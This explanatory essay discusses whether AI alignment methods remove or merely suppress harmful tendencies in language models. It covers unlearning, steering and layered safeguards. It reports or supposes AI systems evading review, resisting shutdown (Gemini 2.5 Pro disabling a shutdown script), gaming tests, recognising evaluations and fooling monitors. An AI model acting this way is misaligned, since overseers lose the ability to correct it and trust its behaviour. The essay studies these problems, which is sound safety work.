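Odds of 4 to 1 mean 80% confidence that the cause was removed. For example, treatment might remove the cause in 100 of 200 models and only suppress the symptom in the other 100. If 80 models in the first group and 20 in the second pass the test, the cause was removed in 80 of the 100 that pass.

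The starting odds of removal matter as much as the test. Even odds would be optimistic for an unlearning method that takes little compute, because many of the models that Shone and Dunlap examined still favoured the right answers. A developer who starts at 20% confidence in removal reaches only 50% after the same result.

If a second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it passes 64 of the 80 genuine cases and 4 of the 20 suppressed ones, so confidence rises to 94% (64 of 68). But the 20 suppressed models may have passed the first test because it can't reach their remaining route to the behaviour. If the second test can't reach it either, the same 100 models pass again and confidence stays at 80%.

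*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports attempts to restore forgotten knowledge in a model called Yi-6B. Reworded questions, a jailbreak, and examples in the prompt all failed, but retraining worked. Counting the three failures as independent signs of deletion would have led to a very confident but wrong conclusion, because all three methods left the weights unchanged. The same caution applies to the dissociated models, which passed a test of their answers and a probe of their activations. It is better to change the weights in one test and the prompts in another than to run two tests of the same kind.

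### Results for each family of methods

In the table, "shown" means that treated models behaved much like models without the cause, and "refuted" means that the cause evidently survived. "Unclear" means that the test lacked a control that could show whether the cause was removed. Other researchers may have run some of the tests marked "not tried". Filters have no row because they leave the model unchanged.

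The entries cover particular models and methods. A family of methods can include both successes and failures, so unlearning has two rows. The last column shows whether treated models matched models trained without the suspected cause.

| Method family | Training-like or reworded prompts | Relearning | Recovery with the method in place | Further training | Retraining without the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
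| Data filtering and removable modules | Not tried | Shown | Not tried | Not tried | Shown |
| Output supervision | Refuted | Unclear | Unclear | Mixed | Refuted, narrowly after 10,000 good examples |
| Feature constraints during training | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Refuted for BLOCK-EM | Unclear |
| Unlearning by small edits | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted in part for RMU | Refuted | Refuted |
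| Unlearning followed by distillation | Not tried | Shown in small models | Not tried | Not tried | Shown in small models |
| Circuit breakers | Not tried | Unclear | Unclear | Not tried | Unclear |
| Steering and clamping | Not tried | Does not apply, as the weights stay the same | Refuted as a complete bottleneck | Not tried | Refuted for honesty steering |

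## When is suppressing a symptom enough?

Researchers have shown that some methods can remove the knowledge behind a harmful behaviour, but not a harmful tendency. Developers mostly have to address misalignment with methods that may only suppress it. Some researchers argue that suppression will fail as AI systems become more capable, because a system that is good at solving problems will also be good at getting around whatever blocks it.

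### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives an early version of this argument. Its example is a hypothetical AI with the goal of making people happy. The programmers notice that the AI plans to give people heroin, so they add a large penalty for that. The AI switches to cocaine. When they penalise every prohibited drug, it starts to research a new drug, and after further patches it considers paying humans to administer the heroin.

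If $U(a)$ is how well an action $a$ serves the AI's goal and $P(a)$ is the penalty, the AI picks

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A}\,[U(a)-P(a)],$$

where $A$ is the set of actions it has thought of. Suppose that heroin scores 100, cocaine 99 and telling jokes 10. With a penalty of 100 on each drug, the AI tells jokes and the problem seems solved. The problem comes back as soon as a smarter version adds a third drug to $A$, although neither the goal nor the penalties have changed.

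The replacement tends to resemble the forbidden action because, as *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, the forbidden action probably scored highly on the AI's goal, and similar actions will often score highly too.

Arbital's entry sets three conditions: the AI has to search for actions that serve its goal, the world has to offer too many similar actions for anyone to list, and the programmers have to be unable to specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because a programmer can check every square. In a comment on the entry, a reader named Paul objects that reasonable people wouldn't build an AI to maximise one thing and then patch it with penalties, because such a design looks doomed from the start.

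Developers don't build language models that way, but fine-tuning does minimise an explicit loss, and BLOCK-EM added a penalty to it. The training algorithm then found directions that the penalty didn't cover, and misalignment returned through them without the model having to plan anything.

### Deception without a deceptive thought

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute extends the argument to blocks inside the AI. His example is an AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory. Training has given it an internal mechanism that shuts down any thought that might lead to deceiving people.

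The AI notices that long instructions delay the laboratory. The delays occur because human operators review the instructions, but the mechanism blocks thoughts about the review, so the AI treats the delays as an unexplained fault. When its attempts to analyse the fault keep stalling, it translates the problem into an abstract network of nodes and weights, a format it normally uses for strategy games. The mechanism has never had to act on such networks. Working in this format, the AI finds that it can avoid the delays, and in effect get past the reviewers, by sending the instructions on a particular weekday after a dozen or so much shorter requests.

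No single step in this story is deceptive. Soares concludes that deceptiveness isn't a simple property of thoughts that a developer can train away. Deceiving the operators would serve the AI's objectives. That is a fact about the world, and a general problem-solver is good at exploiting such facts. A developer can penalise thoughts about deceiving people without making the AI much less useful, but training it not to look at problems from a new angle would severely impair it.

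Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect a real AI to reason this way. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher who read a draft, asked why the AI would need such an elaborate method when a more mundane one might work, and Soares agreed that this was a fair question.

Soares sees two possible solutions. A developer could remove a cause by making the fact false, so that deceiving the operators wouldn't serve any of the AI's objectives. Alternatively, the developer could ensure that the AI never combines its ways of thinking so as to notice and exploit the fact. Soares doesn't rule out this second solution, which is a form of suppression, but he thinks it requires a much deeper understanding of the AI's workings than most supporters of the solution expect.

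A computer experiment from around 2000 shows that something can evade a test without being able to think. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to pause replication in the test environment and resume it outside. This strategy arose through evolution, and the deception depended more on the environment and the test than on anything inside the organisms.

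### Which premises have evidence?

The argument assumes that harmful behaviour helps the model achieve a goal. Claude Mythos 5's attacks during the UK AI Security Institute's test are good evidence that this can happen in current models, since the attacks served its assigned task. Anthropic notes that the cyber safeguards it deploys with its general-release models were off, so the test shows what the model would attempt, not how often a protected version would succeed. But not all misalignment fits the assumption. For example, when a model trained on bad car advice recommends robbing a bank, the recommendation doesn't obviously serve any goal of the model's.

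A second route to the behaviour also has to exist. Cui and colleagues' work on clamping and the BLOCK-EM experiments both provide solid evidence that one does, at least for the features they blocked. In both cases, though, something outside the running model found the route, either an optimiser that the researchers applied to the activations or further training.

Soares's argument depends on the model finding a way around the block itself, through ordinary reasoning and with its weights unchanged. This is mostly extrapolation. The closest evidence is that some models partly recover from steering while they write an answer, but that is much less than working around a block to reach a goal.

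The argument's most important premise is that a model's problem-solving skills will generalise to new situations faster than its restraints do. Soares is right that developers can't remove general skills such as simplifying a problem, but restraints can generalise too. Kutasov and colleagues' training on ethical reasoning improved Claude's behaviour in situations quite unlike the training examples. Nobody knows whether restraints will generalise as fast as skills in much more capable systems.

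Good behaviour in current models can't settle this. Soares expects training against deception to look easy while an AI is immature, so early success is weak evidence against his view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is likewise very worried about future models, though he judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned. Testing whether the same sort of block fails more easily as models get larger would provide more useful evidence.

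### Will steering stop working?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) looks for such a trend. Weak steering may have no effect because the model recovers from it, while strong steering makes the model incoherent. If $\alpha_{\text{effect}}$ is the lowest strength that changes the behaviour and $\alpha_{\text{break}}$ is the strength at which the model breaks down, steering is useful only when

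$$\alpha_{\text{effect}}<\alpha<\alpha_{\text{break}}.$$

The worry is that this window narrows as models improve and eventually closes.

The test was to ask Google's Gemma 3 models, which come in several sizes, what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). A steering direction built from the words "owl" and "hawk" pushed the models towards answering "owl", and five simple coding questions measured the damage to their other abilities. As the steering got stronger, the smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still code, but the largest became incoherent first. On two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the gap between the strength that changed the answer and the strength that damaged other abilities also narrowed as the models got larger.

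More capable models may also resist steering because they understand their own text better and may notice and correct an odd statement. Models can already detect steering to a small extent, and fine-tuning can strengthen that ability fairly easily. The author also suggests that resistance to steering might develop as quickly as awareness of being tested, which went from its first clear signs in a Claude model in March 2024 to a serious obstacle for evaluators by February 2026.

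The experiment is small and uses one of the simplest forms of steering. Its author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly across their layers, which would make it hard to impose a specific false fact but might matter less for steering towards honesty. Indeed, the honesty steering described earlier worked in a model with 70 billion parameters. One commenter tested a different steering method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear limit.

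So the evidence doesn't show that steering in general is about to fail. But as the author points out, a developer who relies on steering for safety and expects better methods to arrive in time is also relying on researchers to keep inventing them.

### What an incomplete method can do

Steering has already been useful in a large commercial model. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Nanda and colleagues, a direction built from a single pair of prompts worked better than features from sparse autoencoders, although the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

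The steering only had to weaken the model's awareness of being tested for long enough to take a measurement. It didn't have to remove that awareness or hold up against an attacker. Nanda and colleagues don't think the steering direction created the misalignment it revealed, but they say researchers need to check for this.

They conclude from cases like this that researchers should judge a method by its results on a proxy task, a concrete problem in today's models that stands in for the problem researchers ultimately care about. One of their examples is stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, whether or not those methods look inside the model.

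Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This correction addressed a cause of the behaviour without anyone having to examine the model's activations. However, the research organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the same correction.

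A proxy task can also give misleading results. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. Similarly, models that passed the standard questions for emergent misalignment still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data. Measured results are therefore a good basis for choosing between methods, but they justify relying on suppression only in conditions like those of the test.

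Nanda and colleagues expect that, if powerful AI arrives soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models, so methods that work now have a reasonable chance of working on them too. Soares expects the decisive abilities to be ones that current models lack, and Nanda and colleagues don't refute this. A commenter on their article raised a different objection, that focusing on foreseeable results steers researchers away from the open-ended curiosity behind most major scientific discoveries.

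### Layers and their shared weaknesses

A safeguard doesn't have to be complete if others cover its gaps. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Neel Nanda argued that researchers can't know everything a model is thinking, but that detecting most of the concepts it uses, most of the time, should help when combined with other techniques.

How much layers help depends on whether they fail together. Suppose that a share $c$ of harmful attempts gets past every layer, and that each of three layers independently misses a share $m$ of the rest. The share that gets past all three is

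$$c+(1-c)\,m^3.$$

If $c$ is zero and each of the three layers misses 10% of attempts, only 0.1% of attempts succeed. If $c$ is 5%, meaning that 5% of attempts defeat all three layers, each layer can still miss 10% overall, with $m$ at about 5.3%. But about 5% of attempts now succeed, fifty times as many. Testing each layer by itself would not distinguish the two cases.

Shared failures have happened. Mythos 5 claimed in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and those claims also led a monitor to conclude that nothing was wrong. A layer can also be missing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the 133 million chats between May 2025 and April 2026. If developers rely on a filter to make up for an incomplete internal method, a filter failure exposes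 whatever the internal method left behind.

If Soares is right, safety layers will more often fail together when the system is capable, because a system that searches for a way through will look for the plan that every layer misses. However, some layers don't have to anticipate the plan. Ofria tried to make his test environment harder to recognise, but *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* reports that he finally succeeded by watching for the unwanted behaviour itself and shutting it down when it began. He never removed the pressure to replicate faster. This kind of suppression can work if someone can recognise the harm early and stop it.

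### Good behaviour where nobody can test it

For some kinds of harm, developers might not get a chance to correct the first failure. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls a situation a dangerous input if an AI could successfully go rogue in it, and a safe input otherwise. Developers can't safely test whether an AI would reject a catastrophic option on a dangerous input, so they have to infer this from its behaviour on safe ones. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental problem in controlling an AI's motivations.

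He breaks the task into four steps. First, developers ensure that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs, and check this accurately. Second, they establish that it isn't behaving well just to mislead them about what it would do on dangerous inputs, which would be faking. Third, they study how its behaviour generalises until they have good reason to expect it to follow instructions on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive. Fourth, they give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

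None of these steps requires fully explaining where a harmful tendency came from, or even removing it completely. Carlsmith would accept an AI that still had such a tendency if its instruction-following reliably prevailed. He therefore asks for less than removing the root cause, but for more than most safety tests provide, because the good behaviour has to extend to situations that the tests can't include.

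In practice, the third step will probably require some knowledge of causes. With Dubiński and colleagues' models, for example, someone who knew about the insecure code could have predicted which prompts would bring the misalignment back. Carlsmith lists tools for understanding an AI's internals and extensive study of its behaviour among the ways to make progress. He doesn't present his four steps as a solution, and he doubts that they amount to a plan.

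### How the answer depends on the threat

Whether suppression is enough depends on what could find another route, how long the search can continue, and what happens if it succeeds.

| Threat | What could find another route | Is suppression enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user of a hosted model | A few reworded prompts | Often |
| Determined user of a hosted model | A long search through prompts | Only with other layers |
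| Determined user with released weights | Retraining, steering or editing | No |
| Misaligned model, recoverable failure | New situations or later training | Sometimes, with good monitoring |
| Misaligned model, irreversible failure | The same, and perhaps the model's own reasoning | Not on present evidence |

A company that hosts a model can keep its filters and steering in place, watch for repeated attempts to bypass them, and suspend accounts. A refusal that deters a curious teenager is useful even if the model still contains the information needed to make a bomb. A determined user will try many more times, so the company needs safeguards that don't share a weakness and a way to detect the attempts before one succeeds.

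Releasing the weights removes most of these advantages, and the company can't recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. Methods that only hide knowledge then offer little protection against someone with modest technical skill. They may still stop people who would never retrain a model, so their value depends on how much of the danger comes from those people.

With misalignment, the size and reversibility of the harm matter more. If a coding assistant occasionally cheats on a test, the developer can discard the code, correct the training task and learn from the case. Incomplete suppression is acceptable there because each failure does little harm and helps the developer make the next one less likely. If a failure is irreversible, nobody gets the chance to learn from it, so a developer who relies on suppression needs good reason to expect it to hold the first time.

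### What keeps the risk low today

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic bases this rating partly on its view that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and partly on its view that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It is less confident in its safeguards if such misalignment has gone unnoticed, and considers catastrophic harm from it only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

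METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

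The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a closer investigation might have found more evidence in favour of the safeguards. The review supports the conclusion that these models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it gives little reason to think a much more capable model would be safe with the same training and monitoring. Suppression may have reduced the risk, but the case for low risk didn't depend on it.

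An argument that models are safe because their capabilities are limited stops holding as they become more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, separately assessed the risk that AI would greatly speed up AI research. METR, which had extensive access to private data for this review, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

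When developers can no longer argue that a model is too limited to be dangerous, they have no accepted test for showing that it is safe. Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk that more powerful AI systems will try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks.
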